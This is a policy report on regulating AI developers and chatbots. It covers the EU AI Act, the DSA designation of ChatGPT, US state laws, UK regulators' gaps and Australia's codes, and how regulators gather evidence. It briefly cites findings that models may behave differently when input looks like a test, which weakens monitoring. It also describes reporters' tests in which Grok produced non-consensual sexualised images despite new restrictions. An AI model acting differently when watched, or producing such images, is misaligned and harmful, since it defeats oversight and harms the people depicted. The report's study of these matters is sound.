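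A small German company might build a tool for sorting job applications on a model it rents from a frontier developer. From December 2027 the tool will count as high-risk. A German authority will be able to inspect the company, with the same powers over documents and source code as its counterparts in Spain and Ireland. The authority will look at how the tool treats applicants and whether the company checked for bias, but it cannot use Article 92 to test the developer's model.

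If the fault seems to come from a general-purpose model and a national authority cannot get the information it needs about that model, the Act lets the authority ask the AI Office to obtain it. The AI Office must pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days. The German company can also complain to the AI Office about its supplier through the channel that PPC Land describes, but it must give its name, and the supplier may get to read the file. A small company that depends on the model might well keep quiet. Employees of the developer can report anonymously.

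If the frontier developer had built the recruitment tool itself, the AI Office would handle the whole case, but this is not true of every product. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, notes that national authorities remain responsible for AI in regulated products and for AI used by courts, police, border authorities and financial institutions. A developer that sells its own diagnostic software would therefore answer to a national authority for the software and to the Commission for the model.

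The two levels have developed at different speeds. 高, citing a European Parliament briefing, reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025. For now, the Commission can ask a frontier developer for its model's weights, but in much of Europe it was still unclear in spring 2026 whom to contact about a faulty recruitment tool.

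### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT had reported 159 million, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. The resulting duties apply four months after designation, and Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* puts the deadline in January 2027.

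The designation makes little difference to who supervises ChatGPT under the AI Act, because OpenAI built both the model and the product and so already answered to the AI Office. But the Digital Services Act lets the Commission ask about harms that the model rules barely cover. BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) explains that OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights and elections. If a fifteen-year-old in Ireland got the same advice about her epilepsy tablets from ChatGPT, the Commission could demand to see how OpenAI had assessed that kind of risk.

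Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission also gains the power to demand information from the company and from other businesses that may know about a suspected breach, such as a contractor that tested the chatbot. It can interview anyone who agrees to talk, inspect premises and order a company to give access to its databases and algorithms. It can start from the yearly risk report that OpenAI will have to submit, as X does, and from an independent audit that OpenAI must pay for.

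But the Commission gained authority over ChatGPT by classifying it as a search engine, and much of what people do with ChatGPT is not search. In Britain, text that a chatbot generates may fall outside the duties on search even when the chatbot can search the web. OpenAI could make a similar argument in the EU about conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web. How much of the epilepsy case the Commission could examine would depend on whether that argument succeeded.

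The other limit is the size threshold. A companion chatbot built on the same model but with half a million users would fall far below it.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 was the first American state law to regulate frontier developers specifically. Its main requirement is that large developers publish a safety framework explaining how they test their models for catastrophic risks and what they will do about those risks. They must follow this framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about the risks.

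New York's RAISE Act will add a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened registration for the companies the act covers, and describes Illinois's SB 315 as similar. SB 315 adds an annual independent audit requirement, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first in any state.

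| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Who must comply | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, with most duties only for those above $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers above $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers |
| Publication, incident deadlines and whistleblowers | Safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Protection for safety staff who report serious dangers, and an anonymous internal channel at large developers | Safety framework. Critical incidents within 72 hours. No whistleblower rules of its own | Broadly similar duties to California's |
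| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Enforcement, and power to demand more | The attorney general sues, and incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. The law adds no new power to demand documents | The attorney general sues. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules, which could add to what developers file | The audit puts an outsider inside the company, which neither of the other laws does |

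A company that has to comply with all three will probably follow the strictest rule on each point. From January it will have to report incidents to New York within three days, and once the report is written, it gains little by waiting another twelve days to send it to California.

The laws give officials much weaker powers to obtain information than Article 91 does. In the case of the model that might attack power companies, California's Office of Emergency Services could read the developer's framework and its report on the model. If the developer reported that tests had found no serious danger, SB 53 would give the office no power to ask for the tests. The attorney general could use the subpoena powers available in any investigation, but would need a reason to suspect a breach of the law.

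A developer also writes the framework it has to follow. A developer that promises very little can easily comply, while a more careful competitor takes on greater legal risk. The audit in Illinois should make frameworks harder to ignore, but an auditor may have nothing to object to if a company kept a weak promise.

### Cost and trade secrets

Compliance takes up developers' staff time, at the least. The people who best understand a model's dangers will also have to answer several governments' questions about them. The financial cost is unlikely to matter much to a company with $500 million in revenue, and a framework written for California can largely be reused in New York. Duplication is the more serious problem, and it will get worse if every state chooses its own deadline and auditor.

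Ordering changes has a larger drawback. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that interventions become blunter the further upstream they are. If the Commission had a model withdrawn because it could attack power companies, it would also take the model away from hospitals and schools that used it harmlessly. Article 93 partly addresses this by letting the Commission first ask for a specific safeguard or a restriction. The objection also applies only to orders, since hospitals lose nothing when a regulator asks a developer for its test results.

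The objection about trade secrets is harder to dismiss. A model's weights may be a company's most valuable asset, and anyone who copies them has the model. Every outside evaluator with access is another person a thief could target. One of the Commission's first questions to developers was how they prevent such theft.

The implementing regulation tries to deal with this. The Commission must check an expert's security arrangements before appointment, and can end the appointment if they become inadequate. When a case goes to formal findings, only named outside lawyers and experts may read the full file, so the accused company's employees do not see other companies' secrets. Those lawyers and experts have to tell the Commission if they go to work for that company or its competitors in the next three years. The regulation provides for access to the weights and to the computers that hold them,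 so evaluators could work on the developer's machines. It does not rule out copying the weights, however, and a developer would have reason to object to that, especially if it also had to switch off its logs.

The same regulation requires the Commission to consider whether an expert has had a contract with the developer, or with any other provider, in at least the last 12 months. That is sensible, but much of the expertise in testing frontier models is in organisations that developers hire. The Commission may have to choose between experts who know the models well and experts with no ties to the industry.

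California takes a simpler approach. A developer may redact trade secrets from what it publishes, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions as far as secrecy allows and keeps the full version for five years. This places almost no burden on the company, but the public, and usually the state, don't see the material an investigator would most want to read.

### Developers below the thresholds

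Any law that covers only frontier developers must define them. The EU presumes that a model is capable enough to create systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations.

Computing power is easy to measure but an imperfect guide to a model's ability. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters the model uses at any one time and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for a Chinese model that rivalled the best of its day. By this formula, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. As developers learn to train more efficiently, more models of a given ability will fall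 below any fixed threshold.

Revenue has a different weakness. A laboratory could raise billions from investors, train a very dangerous model and sell nothing. California would require it to publish some basic facts about the model when it released it, but not a safety framework. New York's main duties would not apply at all. (A small laboratory that belongs to a rich company does not escape this way in California, because the law counts the revenue of affiliates.)

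Defenders of thresholds reply that a rule for everyone would burden universities and start-ups whose models pose little danger. But a threshold can miss a dangerous model, so it matters who can correct it. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations if it judges the model as capable as those above the threshold, and it can change the threshold without a new Act. In California, a state department will recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. The European arrangement handles unexpected cases better, but creates more uncertainty for developers just under the threshold.

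### Everyday harm

As these laws stand, direct powers would do little to help the girl with epilepsy. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One seizure falls far below that threshold. Even if the chatbot gave the same advice to a thousand teenagers, each case would be a separate incident, and the developer would not have to report any of them.

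The AI Act defines systemic risk more broadly, to include serious effects on public health and fundamental rights across the EU. But the code of practice that most large developers follow focuses on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The AI Office could use Article 91 to ask about medical advice only if it could connect the question to a duty in the Act. The faulty model shared by the bank, the clinic and the letting agency raises the same difficulty. The Commission can reach its developer, but giving worse answers to people with imperfect English probably does not breach any rule for models.

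Supporters can reply that these laws were meant for disasters, and that consumer and data protection agencies are there to deal with other harms. That division of labour is reasonable, but it gives up part of the original argument, because those agencies cannot make the developer repair the shared model.

Direct powers over frontier developers need not be limited to catastrophic risks. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest services to assess risks to children's health, and a legislature could put a similar duty on anyone who supplies a model for use in chatbots. The developer would have to test whether its model tells people to stop taking prescribed medicine, and tell its customers what it found. An investigator could then ask for those tests, even if the chatbot that gave the advice belonged to a company too small to be designated.

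## Are harms missed for want of legal coverage or of resources?

A new legal duty on the companies that supply AI models is worthwhile only if regulators lack the law they need. If existing statutes already cover most harms from AI, more money and better cooperation would do more good than another Act. If they don't, a larger budget would pay for more investigators but wouldn't give them the legal power to act on the harms those statutes leave out.

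### Four assistants under English law

The most direct evidence that coverage is missing is a legal analysis that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the law firm AWO published on 1 December 2025. It concerns what the institute calls Advanced AI Assistants, meaning chatbots and agents that talk fluently, adapt to each user and take on roles such as therapist, lawyer or friend. The analysis examined what the law of England and Wales would do for the person harmed in four realistic cases that the institute invented. The law firm Wiggin reports that the analysis considered areas of law ranging from data protection and consumer law to contract and human rights law.

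Smakman, a researcher at the institute, describes the four cases:

- A wellbeing assistant seems attuned to a user's feelings but misses the signs that her mental health is getting worse, and never refers her to a professional. She comes to depend on it and withdraws from other people.
- A personal assistant manages a user's purchases and investments, and makes decisions that lose him money.
- A legal advice assistant, linked to a legal centre, helps people on legal aid with housing and benefits claims. Its advice is wrong, and they lose income or support they were entitled to.
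- An AI companion talks to a user about many things, including politics. It gradually reinforces one ideology until his views become more intolerant.

The analysis found significant gaps in every case and concluded that the law provides "no meaningful protection", as quoted in MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025). The gaps have different causes, and not all of them are missing statutes.

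The wellbeing assistant probably falls outside medical device law, as the companion chatbot in the epilepsy case does, because its maker claims no medical purpose. Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes* explains that a product's purpose depends on what the company claims in its instructions, labels and advertising, and that disclaimers are not an effective way to limit it. This narrows the gap, since a company that advertised its assistant as a treatment for depression could not escape the rules by adding "not a medical device" in small print.

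The gap for the legal assistant starts with the rules on who may give advice. In England and Wales, the law reserves certain tasks, such as conducting litigation, for authorised lawyers, but anyone may give general legal advice. The legal centre's solicitors answer to a professional regulator, whereas the assistant's developer does not. The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* reports that there are almost no standards written for consumer legal AI tools, and that 58% of the standards that do exist are non-binding guidance. A user who sued would probably have to show that the developer fell below a reasonable standard of care. Smakman points out that nobody has properly defined that standard for an assistant, so it is unclear whether letting the assistant invent legal information would breach it.

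The political companion is the hardest case, because the law does not treat a change of opinion as an injury. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that Parliament had explicitly decided to leave legal but harmful content out of the Online Safety Act, except where it harms children. He said he knew of no British body that regulates ordinary misinformation. This gap in legal coverage is deliberate, and many people would be uneasy about a regulator that judged which political conversations were healthy.

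The analysis is mainly about whether a harmed person could get redress, rather than whether a regulator could act. Smakman's reasons include the user's difficulty in finding out how the assistant worked in a particular case, which would be less of a problem for a regulator with the power to demand documents. Four cases also can't show what proportion of AI harms the law misses, particularly since the institute chose them for their relevance. They do show that uncertainty is common, and the Law Commission warns that uncertainty can prevent companies from getting suitable insurance, so that people harmed may go without help or need the state to pay for it.

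### Whether chatbots give financial advice

An assistant that invests a user's money would probably need the FCA's authorisation. The law is less clear about a chatbot that only answers questions. In general, a business needs authorisation to advise someone on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. Explaining how index funds work does not count as such advice, but telling a retired teacher to sell her government bonds and buy shares in a named company normally would if a person did it for a living.

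The FCA's published position is that people who use general-purpose chatbots are not receiving regulated advice. In July 2026 the Mills Review, led by FCA executive director Sheldon Mills, looked at how AI could change personal finance. According to The News International's *UK regulator may bring ChatGPT, Claude under its rules* (2026), the review found that more than a quarter of British consumers believe chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini provide financial advice. Very few realise the usual protections don't apply. Mills recommended that the FCA decide within three to six months whether to expand its "perimeter", the boundary of what it regulates, to deal with these models.

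Others think that some chatbots are already inside the FCA's regulatory perimeter. Fatchett (2026), a solicitor, argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that the FCA's position "deserves serious scrutiny". Fatchett tested that position by asking several widely available models for specific financial advice, but accepts that there are real legal complications. Hughes (2026) reported in *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT* that in September members of the House of Lords also challenged the FCA over whether to bring ChatGPT within its remit.

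On 22 October the FCA's head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, said that the regulator would still not advocate new legislation on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

The critics and the FCA disagree about whether the FCA's mandate already covers this harm. If Fatchett is right, it does, and the retired teacher needs a regulator willing to bring a case, not a new law or a bigger budget. If the FCA is right, there is a scope gap that it can't close alone, because the Treasury defines which activities need authorisation. By declining to ask for a change, the FCA is in effect accepting the gap. A reasonable argument for accepting it is that chatbot companies faced with financial regulation might block questions about money, which would hurt people who can't afford an adviser. But more than a quarter of consumers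 already misunderstand what they are getting, and doing nothing won't correct that.

### Products that are not physical

Product safety law has a clearer legal limit. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 covers software only as a component of a tangible product, so its rules can apply to the chatbot in a talking doll but not to the same chatbot on a website, even with twice as many inspectors.

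A phone is a harder case. It is tangible, and the software that comes with it is a component. But the phone's manufacturer doesn't supply a chatbot app that the owner installs, and rules about the phone would probably not cover the app.

The EU has taken a different approach to compensation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective software. Under strict liability, an injured person must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If the girl with epilepsy lived in Ireland, her family could argue that a chatbot which talks teenagers out of taking their medicine is defective. They might win damages, but the directive would not give any regulator the power to change the chatbot.

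### Agents from several suppliers

The EU AI Act assigns companies duties by role. Broadly, a provider develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, while a deployer uses it. Real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than this, according to *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

Suppose a woman in Spain asks her AI assistant to cancel the subscriptions she no longer uses. The assistant contacts her pharmacy's ordering agent, which a different company built, and that agent cancels her repeat prescription for epilepsy tablets. Each agent has done roughly what its maker intended. Under the Act, each agent has a provider, but the two together do not.

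Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, make this point about any chain of systems from several providers. Nobody has to assess the combination before people use it, and no article of the Act deals with one system delegating authority to another. The only two provisions they find that come close are the duties on deployers and the rule that can make a company the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. Neither fits the Spanish case well, because the pharmacy deploys only its own agent, nobody modified anything, and probably neither agent counts as high-risk.

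The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that the Act's existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents", though it calls the Commission's thinking preliminary. The Commission is describing each agent, so its view is compatible with the critics' description of the chain.

Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 partly close the gap. When several components together influence a high-risk decision, authorities are to assess them as one system. If an employer linked three agents to sort job applications, the supplier of one could not escape the rules by saying its agent only read the CVs. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, welcomes this but points out that it works only when the components serve a single high-risk purpose. Agents under separate control that happen to interact, like the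 assistant and the pharmacy's agent, are not treated as one system.

There is some evidence that testing systems separately can miss a danger. Nugteren cites an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, used together, produced software with security weaknesses in 43% of cases, against under 3% when used separately. But the researchers were studying deliberate misuse, so the result is weak evidence of how often agents harm people by accident.

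Finding out what went wrong is also difficult. In a 2025 study that Nugteren describes, an AI system identified the agent responsible for a failed task 53.5% of the time, and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the logs and marked 15–30% of cases as uncertain. Today's models would probably do better, but investigators would still need the logs from every company involved. The Act requires suppliers of parts for a high-risk system to cooperate with its provider, but the assistant's maker and the pharmacy may have no relationship. Little information is public, either. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites an index of 30 agent products in which fewer than 20% of developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than 10% reported outside safety evaluations.

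More engineers could help an authority trace the cancelled prescription, but the chain would still have no provider. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands problem" and argue that requiring providers to disclose information doesn't solve it. The woman still has some protection, because the pharmacy has its own legal duties to her. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes building on that kind of duty. The organisation that uses the AI would remain primarily responsible, but the law would also recognise how developers and integrators contributed to the risk. This seems better than looking for a single party to blame, especially as the pharmacy could not have known how a stranger's assistant would phrase its request.

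### What regulators say they lack

The best evidence for the other explanation comes from the February hearing at which Breeze discussed misinformation. The Joint Committee asked Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC whether they needed more money, expertise or powers. All three said the technology was moving fast, but only the EHRC pressed for money.

The EHRC's chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said that its budget was set at £17.1 million in 2012, then the minimum it needed to perform its statutory functions, and has stayed there since, although she expected a small increase in the coming year. She put the loss in spending power at 35%, which implies that the EHRC would need about £26 million to match its 2012 budget. Meanwhile, it has taken on more work, including gender pay gap reporting. The government had promised to discuss future capacity with regulators before its spending review, but Stephenson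 said it did not do so with the EHRC.

She saw the issue as "less about powers" and more about capacity, and did not complain about discrimination law. The EHRC has strong powers to gather evidence and can examine the data behind a system that seems to discriminate. She gave the example of an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software did not recognise him. The software was worse at recognising black faces. The driver could not have afforded to go to court without the EHRC's support. Discrimination law already covered his case, so the number of drivers the EHRC can help depends mostly on how many lawyers it can pay.

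Breeze, by contrast, said Ofcom was "resourced to meet" the challenge posed by the pace of change. He said it had about 100 technology experts and about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. He also estimated that the Online Safety Act covers around 150,000 services. That is more than 900 for each expert, even if the two groups don't overlap, so Ofcom must leave most services unexamined. But the limits he described were in Ofcom's mandate. It has no powers over the companies that develop models, and relies on its relationship with the AI Security Institute to learn about them.

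The ICO's witness, William Malcolm, said that his office could "always use more to do more" but worked within its budget. He was more interested in powers about to take effect under the Data (Use and Access) Act, which will let the ICO compel witnesses and require a technical report from an outside expert at the company's expense. The second power is a legal change that also eases the need for resources, because a regulator that can charge the company for outside expertise needs fewer engineers of its own. Giving the EHRC a similar power might be cheaper than restoring its budget, though it would not cover the driver's legal fees.

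Computer Weekly concluded from the hearing that regulators lack capacity rather than statutory powers. This is fair for discrimination but too broad for AI as a whole. Breeze first said he could not think of a harm that fell outside the remit of all three regulators, but later described one when discussing misinformation. Malcolm accepted that there were "open questions" about the models underneath AI products. He also said it is often hard to see where in a supply chain an AI agent's decision happens, or even whether it happens in Britain.

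A third possibility is that a regulator has both the law and the staff but prefers not to use them. Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* found that the ICO, the FCA and Ofcom had issued guidance on AI and discussed good practice but had avoided enforcement. Ofcom's unfinished case against X is an exception.

### Australia's codes

Australia brought chatbots under its existing online safety regime. The Online Safety Act 2021 lets the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, require an industry to draft a code, which the commissioner then approves and enforces. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) compares the code that now covers chatbots with new laws in New York and California and with OpenAI's policies.

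The British Act's coverage depends largely on features such as sharing and search, whereas the Australian code starts from whether a system could generate harmful material. A provider must assess the risk that its chatbot will produce restricted content such as sexually explicit material, encouragement to self-harm or instructions for violence. If the risk is high, it must check users' ages and control access. If the risk is medium, it can choose between age checks and measures that make harmful answers less likely. Providers also have to handle complaints, report to the commissioner every year and employ trust and safety staff. The maximum penalty is 49.9 million Australian dollars.

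The code also applies to sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. It requires less of them than Rei-Anderson feared an extended British Act would. A site must make its customers agree to follow the law and the code, and it must enforce those terms. It must also provide a way to complain and must report to the commissioner.

New York and California instead wrote new laws for companion chatbots, so they had to define the term. New York excludes tools "primarily designed and marketed for" purposes such as research or technical help, while California excludes only those "used only for" such purposes. Fraser and colleagues therefore think California's law appears to cover ChatGPT and New York's might not. Both states require a chatbot to refer users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and both let people who are harmed sue. New York also requires the chatbot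 to remind users every three hours that it is not human. Fraser and colleagues doubt this reminder will help much, since people can become strongly attached to a chatbot while knowing what it is.

Ciriello and co-authors consider Australia's approach the most balanced, but find that it contains few measures against unhealthy relationships with chatbots, such as emotional dependence. OpenAI's policies go further on this, but no regulator can enforce them. The paper compares only written rules, so it can't show whether Australian teenagers are any safer. Ciriello has an honorary advisory role with Australia's eSafety Commissioner, which the paper discloses.

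A country can close a gap in legal coverage without creating a new regulator, as Australia did, and can do so fairly quickly if its existing law lets the regulator demand codes. But the Australian code covers only the content it lists. A chatbot that told a fifteen-year-old she could stop her epilepsy tablets would probably not breach it, because the advice is neither sexual nor violent and was not meant to encourage self-harm. The two American laws would probably not cover her case either, because she never mentioned suicide.

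Fraser and colleagues would add a general duty of care, requiring providers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in their users' best interests. This duty would be much more likely to cover the epilepsy advice. Companies would object that they could not know in advance what it required, and Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that such pressure led Britain to turn its early plan for a broad duty of care into fairly specific rules.

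### Which explanation fits which harm

Discrimination by employers and service providers is missed mainly for lack of resources. The Equality Act applies, and the EHRC can get the evidence but lacks the money to bring many cases. The same is probably true of false advertising for chatbots.

A lack of legal coverage explains better than a lack of resources why regulators miss illegal images made in standalone Grok, unsafe chatbots that are not part of a physical product, and political influence on adults. Parliament may well prefer to leave the last of these gaps open.

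For several harms, it is harder to tell whether legal coverage or resources are lacking. For example, the law firm Ashurst thinks a shopping agent that gathers information from several websites could count as a search engine under the Online Safety Act, which would mean Ofcom already has a mandate over it. The table sets out what would settle this and four other doubtful cases.

| Doubtful case | Coverage is missing if | Resources or willingness are missing if |
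|---|---|---|
| A general chatbot recommends a particular investment | A court rules that this is not regulated advice | A court rules that it is, and the FCA still brings no cases |
| A wellbeing assistant overlooks a user's decline | The maker's advertising and instructions make no medical claims | They do make such claims, and the MHRA has not checked them |
| A chatbot sold without health claims gives dangerous medical advice | Tests reveal a pattern of bad answers, but a court rules that consumer law does not apply | Consumer law applies, and nobody has run the tests |
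| Agents from different suppliers cause harm together | Investigators reconstruct the events and find that no company broke a rule | The logs point to a breach, but no authority has the staff to trace it |
| A shopping agent directs users to fraudulent sites | A court rules that the agent is not a search engine | It is one, and Ofcom has not examined it |

Most of these tests need a regulator to bring a case that it might lose. Litigation is an expensive way to find out what a statute means, and an agency with a frozen budget will be reluctant to try it. A shortage of money can therefore leave the law untested and make it look weaker than it is.

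The complaints that regulators turn away would be evidence that is easier to gather. Each regulator could record whether it closed an AI complaint because the conduct was outside its mandate, because it could not get proof, or because it had no staff available to take the case. A year of these records from the 13 or more British regulators that deal with AI would show Parliament what regulators lack far better than four hypothetical cases or an afternoon of testimony.

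## Can regulators get evidence about a system that keeps changing?

A regulator with a clear mandate and enough staff can still lose a case for lack of proof. An inspector can take apart a toaster that caught fire. In the epilepsy case, the inspector has a record of one girl's conversations, but the version of the chatbot she talked to may no longer exist.

### Why one bad answer is hard to investigate

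Suppose the girl's family complains in June about advice she got in March, and the company replaced its model in April. The regulator can test the current chatbot, but its answers, safe or dangerous, are weak evidence about the old one. To repeat the March conversations, the regulator would need the old model's weights, the hidden instructions the company gave it, any filters that checked its replies, and the settings that control how random its word choices are. A change to any of these can change the advice. If the company rents its model from a developer, it probably never had the weights, and the developer may have since withdrawn that version.

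Even the right version may not give the same answer every time, because a chatbot usually picks its words partly at random. If each try independently has probability *p* of producing a harmful reply, the chance that *n* tries produce none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a system gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 tries on average, there is a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) that 500 test prompts will produce none. A regulator would need about 2,995 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, because 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ is about 5%.

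| Rate of harmful replies | Chance that 500 prompts show none | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Less than 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 |

A company whose chatbot passed all 500 tests could truthfully advertise the result and still have a dangerous product. With 95% confidence, 500 tests without a harmful reply rule out only rates of harmful replies above about 1 in 167. The rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean 50 harmful replies a day if 50,000 people a day asked the chatbot about medicines.

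Sending a few thousand prompts is cheap, though somebody has to check the replies. The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. Suppose one user in 500 has complained to the chatbot about their tablets over several evenings, and half of these users then get the harmful advice. The overall rate is still one in 1,000. But a tester who opens a new account for every prompt might never see the advice, even after a million prompts, because it appears only after a long conversation or when the chatbot has stored information from earlier conversations.

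The same test becomes easy with the girl's transcript. The tester could load the conversation up to the bad advice, then ask for the next reply several times. If the chatbot gives the harmful reply half the time at that point, five tries have a 97% chance of producing it at least once. This works only if the tester also has the version of the chatbot she used and whatever it had stored about her.

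The girl may be able to hand over her own conversation, but only the company can search its logs for other teenagers who got the same advice. The company also usually decides how long to keep those logs. Deleting old conversations is often good practice because it protects users' privacy, but it can also destroy evidence.

A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, so watching a model in ordinary use is becoming a less reliable check.

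### What reporters could prove about Grok

In January 2026, after X announced that it had restricted Grok, journalists tested the chatbot without access to any of the company's records. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters asked it for sexualised pictures of people who had not consented. The reporters used photographs of themselves and their colleagues, fully clothed, and invented the stories about them.

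The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, a longer version of the report, gives the results. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualized images in response to 45 of the reporters' 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person pictured was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. When they tried again on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts.

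This is good evidence that X's restrictions were incomplete. Grok failed so often that the sampling problem hardly mattered. At the January rate of 82%, two prompts would have a 97% chance of producing at least one such picture. The reporters also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which refused every time. Those refusals would help a regulator who had to show that a workable safeguard existed.

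The tests can't show whether xAI improved Grok between the two rounds. The prompts' success rate fell from 82% to 67%, but if Grok had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap this large at least one time in ten, and the prompts in the second round may have been different. X and xAI did not answer questions about what they had changed. The reporters also couldn't always tell why a prompt failed. Sometimes Grok gave an error message or drew somebody else, and it described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases.

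A regulator could settle both points by demanding xAI's record of changes and its filter logs. Outsiders also have to stay within the criminal law. The reporters did not ask for full nudity, and they could not lawfully have run the same experiment for sexual images of children. In February, Ofcom announced a behavioural audit using accounts it controls. The audit shares some of the reporters' limits, but Ofcom can follow it with questions that companies are legally required to answer.

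### Orders and duties to keep evidence

On 8 January, before it had opened a case about Grok, the Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about the chatbot until the end of 2026. According to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*, this extended an order from the previous year about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content. The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* describes the order as a preventive measure to ensure that the Commission can get the documents if it needs them.

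The order was well timed, because X had changed Grok by the middle of January. If the Commission had waited until it opened its investigation on 26 January, X could lawfully have discarded some records of how the chatbot worked before the change. But the order was addressed to X, and xAI develops the model. It is uncertain whether "data" includes old versions of Grok and whether X has them to keep. The case was still undecided in early December, and the order expires at the end of that month, so the Commission will have to collect what it needs by then or extend the order again.

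In Britain, Ofcom has a narrower version of this power. It can issue data preservation notices, which stop an online service from altering or deleting the information of a child who has died, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications adopted updated Online Safety Information Powers Guidance*. The girl with epilepsy survived, so such a notice would not protect her conversations even if the Online Safety Act covered the chatbot.

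In other cases Ofcom relies on the threat of prosecution. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a service provider commits a crime if it destroys or alters information that Ofcom has demanded, intending to keep it from Ofcom. The offence protects evidence only once the demand arrives. According to its *Online safety information gathering guidance*, Ofcom generally sends the company a draft first, which would give a dishonest company time to delete evidence. Ofcom may skip the draft when it is worried about this. The ICO has a similar protection, since Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions of Data (Use and Access) Bill* records an offence of destroying or falsifying material.

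The EU AI Act requires companies to keep evidence before anyone has complained. A provider must design a high-risk system to record events automatically, and both the provider and the deployer must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider must keep the technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the system, for ten years. A job applicant who complained about a recruitment tool eight months after her rejection might find that the documentation still existed but the logs of her case had been deleted.

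These duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and they will probably never cover a companion chatbot sold for everyday questions. They also don't require logs to hold enough information to rerun the system. Gardhouse and colleagues trace many of the Act's difficulties with AI agents to its tacit assumption that a system's risks stay relatively stable after release. If risks did stay stable, a regulator could learn about last year's version by testing today's, and would have much less need for the old one.

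Requiring companies to keep old versions would fill part of this gap. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Storing them is cheap, but running them again takes expensive computers, and every extra copy increases the risk of theft. Companies would also have to keep each version's instructions, filters and settings, since the weights alone would not recreate the product.

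### Remote inspections, expert reports and interviews

Once a regulator has a mandate, its investigative powers can be quite modern. Ofcom can require a company to generate new information as well as hand over what it has. According to Ofcom's guidance, this includes running a test Ofcom designs, with prompts or other data it supplies, and repeating the test later to check whether a fix worked. In the Grok case, Ofcom could order X to put several thousand requests to the chatbot and return the results. Ofcom could presumably ask for the same test on the version from early January, if X still had it and could run it.

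Ofcom can also watch a system remotely while it operates or runs a test. This matters for foreign companies, because Ofcom can enter offices only in Britain but can order remote viewing even if a company has no premises there. However, it must give at least seven days' notice. X changed Grok within ten days of first hearing from Ofcom, so a week may be long enough for a problem to disappear before Ofcom sees it.

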